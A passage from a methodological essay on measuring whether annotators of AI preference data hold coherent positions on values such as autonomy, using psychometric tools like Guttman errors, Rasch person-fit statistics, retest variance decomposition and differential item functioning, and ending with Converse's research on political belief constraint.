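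The tester can often distinguish the two by looking at the error variance as well as its share of the total. In this example, the error variance is 1 in both groups, so the second group is no more erratic than the first.

### A formula that gives everyone the same score

For a single annotator, Ghafouri and colleagues offer this formula:

$$\text{Cross}_a = \text{Corr}_{x,x' \in X_{\text{dim}}}\big(r_a(x),\, r_a(x')\big)$$

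Here $r_a(x)$ is the annotator's rating of item $x$, and $X_{\text{dim}}$ is the set of items on one value dimension. A correlation needs two lists of numbers, but an annotator who rates each item once supplies only one, and the formula doesn't specify how to pair the items. The most natural reading is that it uses every ordered pair of different items, so ratings of 10, 50 and 90 produce six pairs, including both 10 with 50 and 50 with 10.

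On that reading, the result depends only on the number of items. The derivation is not from Ghafouri and colleagues' paper, but it is short. Let $d_i$ be the difference between the annotator's rating of item $i$ and her own average rating, so that the $d_i$ add up to zero. Each rating appears $k-1$ times in both lists, so both lists have the same variance, $\frac{1}{k}\sum_i d_i^2$. The covariance is the average product over all $k(k-1)$ pairs:

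$$\frac{1}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} d_i d_j = \frac{\left(\sum_i d_i\right)^2 - \sum_i d_i^2}{k(k-1)} = -\frac{\sum_i d_i^2}{k(k-1)}$$

Dividing the covariance by the variance gives the correlation:

$$\text{Cross}_a = -\frac{1}{k-1}$$

An annotator who rates three items 10, 50 and 90 scores −0.5, as does one who rates them 88, 90 and 91. With eight items, everyone scores −0.14. The only exception is an annotator who gives every item the same rating, because the variance is then zero and the correlation is undefined.

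Using each pair only once doesn't solve the problem, because the result then depends on the order in which the tester lists the items. Suppose she always puts the earlier-listed rating first in each pair. Listing the first annotator's ratings as 10, 50, 90 gives a correlation of +0.5, while listing them as 50, 10, 90 gives −0.5.

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest combining their four consistency measures into an overall reliability score, which a developer could use to weight each annotator's labels in training. The problem would also affect this score. One option is to take the lowest of the four measures. In their basic form, the other three are proportions between 0 and 1, so the negative cross-item score would always be the lowest, and everyone who answered the same number of items would receive the same negative weight. Their main analyses of labelling data don't have this problem because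 they use other measures, such as rating differences between similar prompts and an inconsistency ratio for each annotator.

### Comparing an annotator with the item averages

A workable measure has to compare the annotator's ratings with something else, such as other people's ratings of the same items. In this invented example, annotators rate a helpful reply to each of the original four users from 0 to 100.

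| | Sleep | Fasting | Mountain | Blood thinner | Spread of differences | Correlation with averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average annotator | 80 | 60 | 40 | 20 | | |
| Lena | 90 | 72 | 49 | 31 | 1.3 | 1.00 |
| Omar | 60 | 85 | 25 | 72 | 34.2 | 0.12 |
| Nadia | 95 | 65 | 35 | 5 | 12.9 | 1.00 |

The tester subtracts each item's average rating from the annotator's own. For Lena this leaves 10, 12, 9 and 11. Their mean, 10.5, estimates her position relative to other people, and their standard deviation, 1.3, measures how much her answers vary around it. Omar's differences are −20, 25, −15 and 52. They also average 10.5, so he and Lena would get the same total score, but his standard deviation is about 26 times as large.

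Nadia ranks the four requests in the same order as everyone else but would still look somewhat erratic on this measure, because she uses more of the scale. Survey researchers avoid this problem with the person-total correlation, which correlates a person's answers with the item averages. However, this correlation is unreliable for people who use very little of the scale. Someone who rates the items 88, 90, 91 and 89 could score almost anything, because tiny differences determine the result. It is therefore sensible to look at both measures.

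Both also assume that the average order is right for everybody. The tester can avoid this by asking the annotator to rank the risks and scoring her against her own ranking.

### Comparing two halves of a test

A second approach doesn't need other people's ratings, but the annotator must have answered items on several values. The tester splits the items on each value into two halves with similar locations and averages the annotator's scores on each half. She then correlates the two lists of averages across the values.

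For example, suppose an annotator's first-half scores for autonomy, privacy, candour, politeness and political neutrality are 4.5, 2.0, 3.5, 1.5 and 4.0, and her second-half scores are 4.0, 2.5, 3.0, 2.0 and 4.5. The correlation is 0.91, so she mostly scores high on the same values in both halves. Correlating the halves this way avoids the problem with the published formula because each value has a matched pair of scores.

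Goldammer, Stöckli and colleagues (2024), in *Careless responding detection revisited*, call this measure personal reliability and say it needs at least three scales. They tested it against 13 other indirect measures of careless answering. In their first experiment, 357 conscripts in Switzerland watched a five-minute video of an actor playing a candidate for promotion, then rated his personality on 60 items. This task is closer to annotation than the usual one of rating oneself. The researchers told one group to answer carefully, another to answer the last third carelessly, and a third to answer everything carelessly. They also told the two careless groups to avoid getting caught.

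Personal reliability, averaged over several random splits, tended to be the most accurate measure. In a random pair of one careful and one partly careless participant, it would rank the careless one as less consistent 86% of the time, or 88% if that participant had been careless throughout. The corresponding figures for the person-total correlation were 78% and 85%. When the researchers combined all the effective measures and allowed 5% of careful participants to be wrongly flagged, they identified 69% of the partly careless group. Absurd statements such as "I have never used a computer", a common direct check, identified 35%.

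These results are about careless participants, though, who rush and give answers unrelated to the content. Ruth reads every item and gives an opinion she would repeat next week, so a measure may not detect her as easily.

Personal reliability has a problem similar to the group one. If someone holds a moderate position on every value, her half-scores are nearly all the same, so her correlation could be close to zero even if she is perfectly coherent. The measure also pools all the values, so it can't show whether an annotator is incoherent about autonomy or about another value.

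### Guttman errors

For yes-or-no answers on one value, the tester can count each annotator's Guttman errors. A Guttman error is a pair of items where the annotator says no to the one that is easier to endorse and yes to the harder one. *A Response-Time-Based Latent Response Mixture Model* lists this count among the common checks for careless answers.

Ruth and Tom each accept two of the original four risks. Tom helps with the two mildest, so he makes no errors. Ruth makes three errors. She declines to help the student but helps the person fasting and the patient, which makes two, and she declines to help the climber but helps the patient, which makes the third. Anyone looking only at their total scores would place them at the same position and have no reason to doubt either.

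Someone who says yes to $r$ of $n$ items can make at most $r(n-r)$ errors, so testers often divide the error count by that maximum, as *Contrasting multistage and computer-based testing* describes. Ruth's maximum is four, which gives her 0.75. Ines and Paul each gave the same answer to every item, so they couldn't have made an error, and the test can't measure their coherence. Vera, who cares about the law and not about autonomy, makes two errors out of a possible seven on the balanced eight-item set, which shows that her answers don't quite fit but doesn't explain why.

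Guttman errors depend only on the order of the items, so a reversal between two almost equal risks counts as much as one between very unequal risks. An alternative called U3 weights each item by the log odds of its popularity, $\ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$, where $\pi$ is the share of annotators who endorse it. The tester adds up the weights of the items that an annotator endorsed and checks where the sum falls between the highest and lowest possible sums for that number of endorsed items.

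Suppose 90%, 60%, 40% and 10% of annotators would help the four users. An annotator who helps the student and the climber but not the other two has reversed only the two middle items. She scores 0.25 on the Guttman measure and 0.16 on U3, while Ruth scores 0.75 and 0.84. *Confidence in mathematics is confounded by responses to reverse-coded items* cautions that U3 becomes unreliable on short tests, and that Guttman errors can miss subtler kinds of misfit.

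### Person fit

Person-fit statistics use the full measurement model, including how far apart the items are. In the Rasch model, people with the same total on the same items get the same estimated position. With the item locations from the eight-item table, Ruth and Tom both have an estimated position of −0.44. Under the model, someone at that position has a 96% chance of helping the student, 74% of helping the faster, 28% of helping the climber and 2% of helping the patient. Tom's pattern has a probability of 0.50, and Ruth's has a probability of 0.0005, about a thousand times lower.

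Two common statistics start from the residual, which is the difference between an answer $x_i$ (1 for help, 0 for decline) and its predicted probability $p_i$. *TopicResponse* (2016) gives the standard approach. Outfit averages the squared residuals after dividing each by its expected size, and infit adds them up before dividing:

$$\text{outfit} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i \frac{(x_i-p_i)^2}{p_i(1-p_i)}, \qquad \text{infit} = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-p_i)^2}{\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)}$$

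As with the Berkeley project's fit statistic, both should be around 1. A third statistic, $l_z$, compares the log of the pattern's probability, $l$, with what the model would expect for someone at that position:

$$l_z = \frac{l - E(l)}{\sqrt{\text{Var}(l)}}, \qquad l = \sum_i \big[x_i \ln p_i + (1-x_i)\ln(1-p_i)\big]$$

Large negative values mean that the pattern is surprisingly improbable.

| | Ruth | Tom |
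|---|---|---|
| Requests accepted | 2 | 2 |
| Guttman errors | 3 | 0 |
| Outfit | 18.3 | 0.2 |
| Infit | 4.4 | 0.3 |
| $l_z$ | −6.0 | 0.7 |

About 70% of Ruth's outfit comes from a single answer, her decision to help the patient, because one very unexpected response can raise outfit sharply. Infit gives less weight to items like this one. Tom's low values mean that his answers follow the expected pattern more closely than the model predicts. His values fall below the lowest that the Berkeley project accepted, which shows how little these statistics mean with only four items.

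The tester estimates the annotator's position from the same answers she is checking, so $l_z$ does not follow the normal curve, under which a value below about −1.64 would be a 5% event. *Simplicity Above Elegance* (2026) explains that the statistician Tom Snijders showed this in 2001 and that his corrected version of $l_z$ allows for the estimation.

In the Swiss experiment, these statistics were better at detecting people who had been careless for part of the questionnaire than people who had been careless throughout. The figures were 81% and 71% respectively for $l_z$, and 80% and 66% for outfit. A plausible reason is that a few careless answers stand out against a person's other answers, while someone who answers everything carelessly has no usual pattern to depart from. If so, person-fit statistics would be better at finding an annotator who is incoherent on a couple of items than one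 who has no position at all.

A tester borrowing existing software should also check what its scale measures. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (Wullschleger, Zarharan et al., 2026) fits the same family of models to crowdsourced labels, but its scale measures each annotator's ability to give the correct label, which suits tasks with a right answer. On questions of autonomy, Ines and Paul would be at opposite ends of a scale of values, but a model of ability would have to treat at least one of them as a poor annotator.

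### Predicting choices between responses

The methods so far depend on the tester having designed the items. Ordinary preference data consists of choices between two responses that differ in many ways at once, so a respect for autonomy might come bundled with better spelling. A choice model can allow for this:

$$P(\text{annotator } a \text{ chooses A}) = \sigma(\theta_a d_i + b_i)$$

Here $d_i$ is how much better response A serves the value than response B, and is negative if B serves the value better. The annotator's weight on the value is $\theta_a$, and $b_i$ is the effect of everything else about the pair, such as accuracy or style. Suppose the value is autonomy, and A respects the user's choice more ($d_i = 2$) but is badly written ($b_i = -1$). An annotator with a weight of 1 has a 73% chance of choosing A. An annotator who gives autonomy no weight has a 27% chance, and one with a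 weight of −0.5, who would rather the assistant overrule users, has a 12% chance.

This is closely related to the two-parameter model from test theory, $\sigma(\alpha_i(\theta - \beta_i))$, which lets some items depend more strongly on the position than others. Multiplying out the bracket gives the same form, with $d_i$ in the role of $\alpha_i$. Here, though, the tester scores $d_i$ in advance instead of inferring it from the annotators' choices. The scores could come from independent raters or a language model. *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs* (2023) uses a language model to score responses on several features and predicts choices from the differences in scores, with the same weights for everybody. Giving each annotator her own weights turns this into a way of measuring positions.

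To test whether an annotator is coherent, the tester fits a weight to some of their choices and checks whether it predicts the others. The fit alone doesn't show coherence, because the procedure will find a best-fitting weight for anyone. The tester might estimate the weight from 30 pairs, predict the choices on 10 others, and compare the accuracy of those predictions with that of two simpler models, one that gives everyone the average weight and one that ignores the value.

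The comparison should use the logarithm of the probability predicted for the annotator's actual choice, because this rewards justified confidence and penalizes unjustified confidence. Take a pair with $d_i = 1$ and $b_i = 0$, an average weight of 0.5 and an annotator whose estimated weight is 2. The average weight predicts a 62% chance that she chooses A, and her own weight predicts 88%. If she chooses A, her own weight scores better, at −0.13 against −0.47. If she chooses B, it scores much worse, at −2.13 against −0.97. Over many pairs, her own weight will score better than the average weight only if it carries over to new items.

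If an annotator's position is average, estimating her own weight won't improve predictions of her choices, so she should pass if the average weight predicts them better than ignoring the value does. If she consistently gives autonomy no weight, neither her own weight nor the average will predict better than ignoring the value, but the other considerations should still predict her choices well. The held-out pairs should also come from different areas of life than the pairs used to estimate the weight, so that an annotator can't pass just by having a consistent opinion about doctors.

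Estimating individual weights takes a lot of data. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) tried to predict how people would rank AI responses that the model hadn't seen them rate. A pooled model, which used the same weights for everyone, put 65.8% of pairs in the right order. Giving each person separate weights on the features of a response brought the predicted ratings slightly closer to the real ones, but made no detectable difference to the order. However, the researchers recovered the individual weights poorly. If individual weights don't beat the pooled model, that is therefore only weak evidence of incoherence, unless the tester has shown that the same number of choices would be enough to detect a real position.

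Asking people for their weights doesn't seem to be a good shortcut. In the same research, none of the four ways of using people's stated priorities detectably improved on the pooled model's rankings. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (2024) likewise found that users' rankings of features by importance predicted their later choices poorly. Weights the system learned from their answers did better.

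Ghafouri and colleagues accept that models with parameters for each annotator could absorb some of the inconsistency in preference labels, but they object that such models treat non-attitudes and constructed preferences as the same kind of error. Testing how well a model predicts an annotator's held-out labels doesn't distinguish the two, because an annotator who gives either could fail that test.

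### Transitivity checks

Another check on choices is easy to confuse with a cross-item test. If an annotator prefers response A to B and B to C, she should prefer A to C. Choices with this property are transitive, and a cycle, in which she prefers C to A, breaks it. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* proposes counting how often an annotator is transitive over many sets of three and correcting for luck:

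$$K = \frac{P(A) - P(E)}{1 - P(E)}$$

$P(A)$ is the share of sets on which an annotator's answers are transitive, and $P(E)$ is the share expected by chance. If annotators can declare ties, 13 of the 27 possible combinations of answers are transitive, so $P(E)$ is 0.48. If they must pick a winner, 6 of the 8 combinations are transitive, so $P(E)$ is 0.75. An annotator who is transitive on nine sets out of ten would score 0.81 in the first case but only 0.60 in the second. According to the paper, the measure is unsuitable for forced choices because random answers are so often transitive.

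A transitivity check is cheaper than a retest because annotators don't have to repeat items. But it only shows that a person's choices can be put in order, not that the order reflects a particular value. An annotator who always picks the longest reply would pass, for example. Or suppose each of the four users could receive a helpful reply, a refusal or a lecture. Ruth might rank the refusal first, the lecture second and the helpful reply last for the student, and reverse that order for the patient. Both rankings are transitive, so she would pass, even though her answers don't fit one position on autonomy.

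A theorem in the paper makes the same limit precise. If someone's choices are transitive and cover every pair, some numerical score always reproduces them, such as the number of other options each one beats. The theorem doesn't show what the score measures, which could be respect for autonomy, length or anything else that puts the options in that order.

Failing a transitivity check doesn't prove that an annotator is incoherent about a value. An annotator might fail because they prefer A to B for its accuracy, B to C for its tone, and C to A for its respect for the user's choice. The paper therefore recommends the check only where annotators apply a single fixed criterion, such as grammaticality, and describes it as less suitable for broad criteria like overall quality.

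## How is an incoherent position told from noise and from views about single items?

Guttman errors and fit statistics measure how far Ruth's answers depart from a single position, but they can't distinguish settled opinions about sleep, fasting, mountains and medicine from random clicking. In the original example, she gave the same answers a week later, which makes random clicking unlikely. Ghafouri and colleagues note that the same person rarely rates the same output twice in widely used preference datasets, so developers seldom have this information.

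### The four parts of a rating

A simple model splits each rating into four parts:

$$x_{ait} = \mu_i + T_a + S_{ai} + e_{ait}$$

Here $x_{ait}$ is annotator $a$'s rating of item $i$ at sitting $t$, and $\mu_i$ is the item's average rating. $T_a$ is how far the annotator's position puts her ratings above or below other people's on every item. $S_{ai}$ is her item-specific view, a lasting opinion that her position doesn't explain. $e_{ait}$ is noise, which takes a new value each time she answers.

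Suppose annotators on average rate a helpful reply to the user leaving hospital at 40 out of 100. One annotator usually rates helpful replies 10 points above average, so the model's prediction for her is 50, but she gives this one 75. The extra 25 points could come from a conviction that hospitals keep people too long, or from a careless drag of the slider. Ratings from one sitting give only the sum $S_{ai} + e_{ait}$, and no analysis of them can separate the two terms. If she rates the same reply again a month later, she should give it about 75 if the gap came from a conviction, and nearer 50 if it came from a slip. A single repeat could mislead because the second rating is also noisy, but the two parts can be told apart over many annotators and items.

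Psychologists often call $S_{ai}$ "specific-factor error", the term in *Beyond classical metrics*, because it isn't part of what they set out to measure. The name doesn't suit a test of values well, since an opinion about hospitals is an error only if the tester wanted to know about autonomy in general.

### What two correlations reveal

Assume that all the items are of equal quality, so that each has the same amount of item-specific variation and the same amount of noise. The total variance of the ratings of any one item is then

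$$V = \sigma_T^2 + \sigma_S^2 + \sigma_e^2$$

An annotator's ratings of two different items have only her position in common, so their covariance across annotators is $\sigma_T^2$. Her ratings of one item at two sittings have both her position and her item-specific view in common, so their covariance is $\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_S^2$. Dividing by $V$ gives the cross-item correlation $C$ and the retest correlation $R$:

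$$C = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{V}, \qquad R = \frac{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_S^2}{V}, \qquad \frac{C}{R} = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_S^2}$$

$C$ is the share of the variance that comes from positions, $R - C$ is the share from item-specific views, and $1 - R$ is the share from noise. The ratio $C/R$ is the correlation the items would have if the answers contained no noise. The psychologist Charles Spearman worked out this correction in 1904. If two items have different retest correlations, the tester divides $C$ by $\sqrt{R_i R_j}$ instead.

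Here are two invented groups of annotators whose answers to different items correlate equally weakly.

| | Steady group | Erratic group |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-item correlation | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Retest correlation | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| Share from positions | 30% | 30% |
| Share from item-specific views | 45% | 5% |
| Share from noise | 25% | 65% |
| Corrected correlation | 0.40 | 0.86 |

Nobody could tell these groups apart after one sitting, because with eight items both would have an alpha of 0.77. But the steady group has lasting opinions that are mostly not explained by a general position on autonomy, while the erratic group has positions on autonomy that the test measures badly.

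The two groups also need different remedies. If every annotator rated each item at four sittings and the tester averaged the ratings, the cross-item correlation would rise from 0.30 to 0.59 in the erratic group, because averaging removes most of the noise. In the steady group it would reach only 0.37, and further repetition could not raise it above 0.40.

Personality research offers a rough comparison for judging a corrected correlation of 0.40. Henry, Thielmann and colleagues (2022), in *Test-retest reliability of the HEXACO-100*, had 416 people fill in a well-known questionnaire twice, about 13 days apart. The median retest correlation for single items was 0.65. The questionnaire's four-item scale for unconventionality had an alpha of only 0.54, but total scores on the scale had a retest correlation of 0.78. Under the model above, these figures imply that a typical item's variance was 23%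 shared, 40% item-specific and 37% noise, which gives a corrected correlation of 0.36.

*The Infant and Toddler Curiosity Questionnaire*, in which caregivers described young children at two time points, reports its variance shares directly. Differences between items accounted for 44% of the variance, differences between participants for 13%, the participant-by-item interaction for 23%, and time for almost none, which leaves about 20% for noise. Differences between item averages don't affect correlations, so the correlation between items, corrected for noise, is again 0.36 (13 / (13 + 23)), even though the questionnaire's alpha was 0.87.

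So the steady group looks much like ordinary questionnaire respondents. The item-specific part of their answers may also reflect more than wording. *Nuanced HEXACO* (Henry, Baker and colleagues, 2024) summarises earlier findings that most items in the main personality questionnaires capture something specific to the item that is lasting, partly heritable and visible to people who know the respondent. Personality isn't the same as values, but a tester who expects corrected correlations near 1 will call almost everyone incoherent.

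### What can go wrong with the retest

The calculation assumes that the second answer is a fresh judgement. An annotator who remembers her first rating may repeat it, including its noise, and the model will treat that noise as an item-specific view. Schwarz, Revilla and Weber (2020), in *Memory Effects in Repeated Survey Questions*, asked people the same question twice within one survey, about 20 minutes apart on average. They found that 60% could reproduce their earlier answer, and estimated that memory was the reason for 17%.

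When noisy annotators remember and repeat their earlier answers, they look like people with settled but disorganised opinions. If 17% of the erratic group did this, its retest correlation would rise from 0.35 to 0.46. The item-specific share would appear to be 16% instead of 5%, and the corrected correlation would fall from 0.86 to 0.65.

Placing repeated items among many others limits the effect of memory on the repeated ratings. In *The intrinsic variance of beauty judgment* (2023), participants rated the beauty of 75 images, each shown with a short name. They later rated the images again, and also from the names alone, which showed how well they remembered their ratings. From this and further experiments, Pombo, Brielmann and Pelli concluded that memory is a serious problem when people rate a single image over and over, but changes the variance of repeated ratings by only about 10% in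 sets of nine or more. Images may be easier or harder to remember than chatbot replies, so the figure might differ for replies.

Waiting longer is the other obvious precaution, but annotators may change their minds in the meantime, and those changes count as noise in the model. Henry and colleagues chose about two weeks as a compromise. They cite earlier research in which the median retest correlation for single items fell only from about 0.70 to 0.63 as the gap grew from one day to four weeks.

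Annotators can also improve as they work. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), people labelled techniques of social influence in texts, then relabelled some of the texts after a long stretch of annotation. Their agreement with their own earlier labels averaged 0.44 on a scale where 1 is perfect (0.51 for experts and 0.39 for the rest). The researchers point out that perfect self-agreement would have meant that nobody had learned anything. A tester can reduce the effect of learning by giving annotators practice items before the first sitting.

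A subtler assumption is that noise on one item is unrelated to noise on the next. An annotator in an indulgent mood may violate it by rating every helpful reply a little higher that day, which raises the correlation between items without reflecting a lasting position. Psychologists call this transient error. *A novel way to quantify schizophrenia symptoms in clinical trials* cites an estimate that reliability coefficients can be as much as 24% too high when they leave out such sources of error.

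The personality data contain a likely example. The sincerity scale had an alpha of 0.83 but a retest correlation of 0.75, which under the model gives an impossible item-specific share of −21%. Something probably pushed people's answers to all four sincerity items in the same direction on the same day. The tester can avoid this by correlating answers to one item at the first sitting with answers to a *different* item at the second, so that a passing mood can't affect both.

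A retest repeats an item's exact wording as well as its substance. If a phrase in a reply irritates the annotator, it will irritate her again next month, and her reaction will look like a lasting view about the user's request. Rewording the item can separate reactions to the wording from views about the request. Suppose ratings in the steady group correlate at 0.75 when the wording stays the same but at 0.50 when it changes. Of the 45% that seemed to be item-specific views, 25 points then come from the wording and only 20 from the request itself.

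### Two values mistaken for one, or one faulty item

The steady group's average correlation of 0.30 could come from several patterns. Every pair of items may correlate at 0.30. The items may instead form two sets, one about the body and one about money and adventure, with correlations of 0.60 within each set and 0.04 between them, as in the earlier example. Or seven items may correlate at 0.40 with each other, while the eighth correlates with none of them.

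The split pattern suggests that the tester has mistaken two values for one, as psychologists found in studying utilitarian moral judgement. Correcting for noise makes the split clearer, with correlations of 0.80 within each set of items and 0.05 between the sets. Retest reliability stays high because people are steady on both values. *Modeling unit non-response and validity of online teaching evaluation in higher education* notes more generally that a questionnaire covering several dimensions can seem unreliable because its internal consistency is low, even when its retest reliability is high.

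With only eight items, though, a split can appear by chance, or because three items happen to mention dangerous sports. The tester should write new items about health and about adventure and predict which set each will join. If the predictions hold, annotators may have coherent positions on two narrower values that were mistakenly put on one scale.

When only one item is out of line, this suggests a fault in that item, and its retest correlation helps identify the fault. The least stable item in the personality questionnaire, with a retest correlation of 0.39, was a statement that the respondent wouldn't pretend to like someone to win favours. The most stable, at 0.84, was "I find it boring to discuss philosophy". Henry and colleagues suggest that people imagine a different "someone" on different days (a boss, a friend, a stranger), but have less to imagine when the item is about discussing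 philosophy. This is a speculation they propose testing, but it fits annotation well. If a prompt about stopping a blood thinner doesn't say why the user takes it or who else knows, the annotator has to imagine a patient, and may imagine a different one next time. Adding the missing detail should raise the retest correlation.

If the reply contains a factual error, annotators who notice it will mark the reply down both times, so the item retests well but doesn't correlate with the others. Strong, separate opinions about the subject would produce the same pattern. The simplest way to tell which is the cause is to correct the error and run the item again.

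### Different readings of the criterion

Annotators who agree about autonomy can also answer an item differently because they understand it differently. If the difference follows a group the tester can identify, such as an occupation, it will appear as differential item functioning, in which people from different groups answer an item differently despite holding the same position.

Suppose some annotators are nurses. When they read that a user wants to leave hospital before treatment ends, they picture someone finishing a course of antibiotics at home, which they see every week, while everyone else pictures a patient pulling out a drip. The item's location is 2.5 for most annotators but 0.5 for nurses. Under the Rasch model, 73% of nurses whose position is 1.5 would have the assistant help, compared with 27% of other annotators at the same position.

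A simple difference in averages wouldn't show this. Nurses might favour helping the hospital patient because they favour autonomy in general, in which case they would also be more willing to help the climber and the swimmer. The tester therefore estimates each annotator's position $\theta$ from the other seven items and fits a model to the answers on the suspect one:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{help})}{1-P(\text{help})} = c + \alpha\theta + \beta g + \gamma\theta g$$

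Here $g$ is 1 for nurses and 0 for everyone else. If $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are both zero, nurses and others with the same position answer alike. If $\beta$ is positive and $\gamma$ is zero, nurses find the item easier to endorse by the same amount at every position. If $\gamma$ isn't zero, the gap depends on the position, so the item may measure autonomy more closely in one group than the other.

In the variance model, all of this goes into the item-specific share. The nurses will picture the same patient next month, so they will answer the item consistently on a retest, and researchers who never looked at occupations would conclude that people have idiosyncratic opinions about hospitals.

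Research on hate speech has come close to testing for such differences among annotators. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021) tested whether one factor model fitted both older and younger annotators, and both people high and people low on each of five personality traits. The strictest form of the test failed for age and for some personality traits. That form also requires the groups to have equal noise, so it may have failed only because one group answers more erratically.

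The reanalysis of the Berkeley data in *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* is more suggestive. On average, White annotators gave slightly higher hate speech scores to comments about people of colour. The content that predicted a high score also differed between the two groups. Annotators of colour were more sensitive to material that depends on context, such as emotional commentary about race and conflicts within Spanish-speaking communities. This resembles differential item functioning, but the analysis didn't match annotators on their overall position, so it isn't a full test.

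Even a full test can miss that annotators misread the question. If nurses understood the word "risk" differently than other annotators did in all eight items, their estimated positions would shift, and matching on those positions would not reveal the problem. The test can also miss a single annotator who reads the criterion in her own way, because she belongs to no group that the tester could compare. In those cases someone has to ask annotators what they thought the question meant.

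### Carelessness and habits of rating

An annotator who picks answers at random will have low correlations on everything, and so will a careful annotator who has no opinion about autonomy. Easier items can separate the two, because the careful annotator should still do well when the answer is obvious. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* included pairs of identical responses as a check when people judged how similar responses were. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention can't fully explain the inconsistencies they found in preference labels, because annotators who passed attention checks and rated clear-cut items consistently showed them too.

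Some researchers screen people by correlating all their answers at the first sitting with all their answers at the second. Henry and colleagues did so and removed seven of 423 participants, those at 0.12 or below when the median was 0.66. A tester of values should keep the threshold that lenient. A stricter rule would remove people who have no opinion, whom she is trying to find, along with people who struggled with the language. (Native English speakers averaged 0.69 and the others 0.62.)

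Careless ratings can also be completely stable over time. An annotator who gives every reply a 4 will do the same next month, and only reverse-keyed items or paired choices will show that she is careless.

Milder habits have the same effect. Some annotators give high ratings more freely than others, and this generosity becomes part of $T_a$ because it raises all of a person's ratings. *Warm, lively, rough?*, on judgements of artworks, and *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces* both warn that differences in people's average ratings may reflect either real evaluations or use of the scale. *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) split up the variance in three annotators' ratings of emojis that language models had chosen for sentences. The annotator's identity accounted for 29.1%, the annotator-by-item part for 22.9% and the residual for 32.6%. In a test of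 values, the 29.1% could be mistaken for evidence of positions held across items even if it came entirely from one strict rater and one lenient one.

Scale habits therefore tend to make annotators look *more* coherent than they are. Suppose positions account for 10% of the variance in ratings and generosity for 20%. Items keyed in the same direction will correlate at 0.30. Once the tester reverses the ratings of refusals, generosity lowers them but raises the ratings of helpful replies, so the correlation between the two kinds of item is −0.10. A gap that large between same-keyed and opposite-keyed pairs is a clear sign that the result comes largely from how people use the scale.

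### From the group to one annotator

Variance shares for a group don't show how coherent any one annotator is. The steady group's figures could arise if every annotator had a weak position on autonomy and strong opinions about single items. They could equally arise if 40% of annotators were completely coherent apart from noise, and the other 60% had no position on autonomy, only separate opinions about each item. (If noise is 25% of the variance for everyone, positions account for the other 75% among the coherent 40%, and so for 40% of 75%, or 30%, of the variance in the whole group.) Political scientists have tried to distinguish such cases with mixture models, which sort respondents into types.

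The noise share is also an average. Williams, Martin and Rast (2021) point out in *Putting the individual into reliability* that the usual reliability coefficients assume everyone's answers vary by the same amount, and they propose testing that assumption.

To judge one annotator, the tester can again measure the spread of her departures from a single position, which set Omar apart from Lena. The correlation of those departures between two sittings shows how much of her incoherence is lasting. It should be about 0.64 for a typical member of the steady group, because item-specific views make up 45 of the 70 points that positions don't explain, and about 0.07 for a typical member of the erratic group.

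Those numbers are very different, but eight items are too few to estimate either one well. By the standard approximation for the sampling error of a correlation, a tester using the best cut-off between them would misclassify about 22% of annotators with eight items and about 27% with six. Reducing the error to 5% would take around 26 items, each rated twice. The spread is just as uncertain. If an annotator's departures on eight items have a standard deviation of 20 points, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 13 to 41, or from 12 to 49 with six items.

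Exact repetition of yes-or-no answers can be more informative. Someone choosing at random would repeat all four of Ruth's answers about 6% of the time, and all eight answers on the longer test about 0.4% of the time. If Ruth couldn't have remembered her earlier answers, repeating all eight is good evidence that she wasn't guessing. She could still have been responding to the wording rather than to the requests themselves.

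Psychologists in other areas have found this step hard. Cummins and Hussey (2026), in *The individual-level precision of implicit measures*, examine six indirect measures of attitudes, which are tests meant to reveal what an individual thinks. They argue that these tests still can't do so after 25 years because psychologists never worked out how precise a single person's score is.

With enough items and a second sitting, the explanations should produce different results. The table lists the expected results for each. For the framing test, "high" and "low" refer to agreement between answers to two wordings of the same request.

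| Explanation | Cross-item | Retest | Framing | Further check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent position, little noise | high | high | high | position predicts answers to new items |
| Coherent position, much noise | low, but high once corrected | low | low | averaging repeated ratings raises the cross-item correlation |
| Settled views about single items | low, even once corrected | high | high | all pairs of items correlate weakly |
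| Non-attitude | near zero | low | low | annotator is steady on clear-cut items |
| Constructed preference | varies | moderate | lower than retest | answers shift with the consideration the wording brings to mind |
| Two values mistaken for one | high within each set, low between them | high | high | new items join the predicted set |
| Different reading of the criterion | low on affected items, or high if the reading affects all of them | high | high, unless the new wording settles the meaning | differential item functioning; interviews |
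| Careless answers at random | near zero | low | low | annotator fails items with an obvious answer |
| Same option every time | high until the tester reverses some items | high | high | reverse-keyed items; swapped reply order |
| Generous or sparing use of the scale | high for same-keyed items, lower for opposite-keyed ones | high | high | paired choices |
| One vague item | low for that item | low for that item | low for that item | adding the missing detail raises its retest |
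| One item with a factual error in the reply | low for that item | high | high if the error remains | correcting the error raises its correlation with the others |

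## Do survey respondents hold coherent political positions?

Political scientists have run a version of the cross-item test since the 1960s. Their items are government policies, and a person's position is usually a point on a scale from liberal to conservative. Most people's answers fit that scale badly, and researchers still disagree about whether this is because people lack opinions, the questions are poor, or people hold firm opinions that are liberal on some policies and conservative on others.

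### Constraint between opinions

*The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (Converse, 1964) uses "constraint" to mean how well one of a person's opinions predicts the others. Suppose someone opposes expanding Social Security, the American public pension. If that lets us guess correctly that she also opposes federal aid to schools and steeply progressive taxes, her opinions are constrained.

Logic alone should connect some opinions. For example, nobody can coherently want higher government spending, lower revenue and a healthier budget balance at once. Yet Converse reported that Americans who wanted more welfare services tended to be the most insistent on cutting taxes.

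For his main evidence, Converse compared 1958 candidates for Congress with a national sample of the public from the same year. Both groups answered similar questions on four domestic issues and three foreign ones. He calculated how strongly each pair of answers was associated, on a scale where 0 means no association, and averaged the results, ignoring whether they were positive or negative.

| Average association | Candidates | Public |
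|---|---|---|
| between two domestic issues | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| between two foreign issues | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| between a domestic and a foreign issue | 0.25 | 0.11 |
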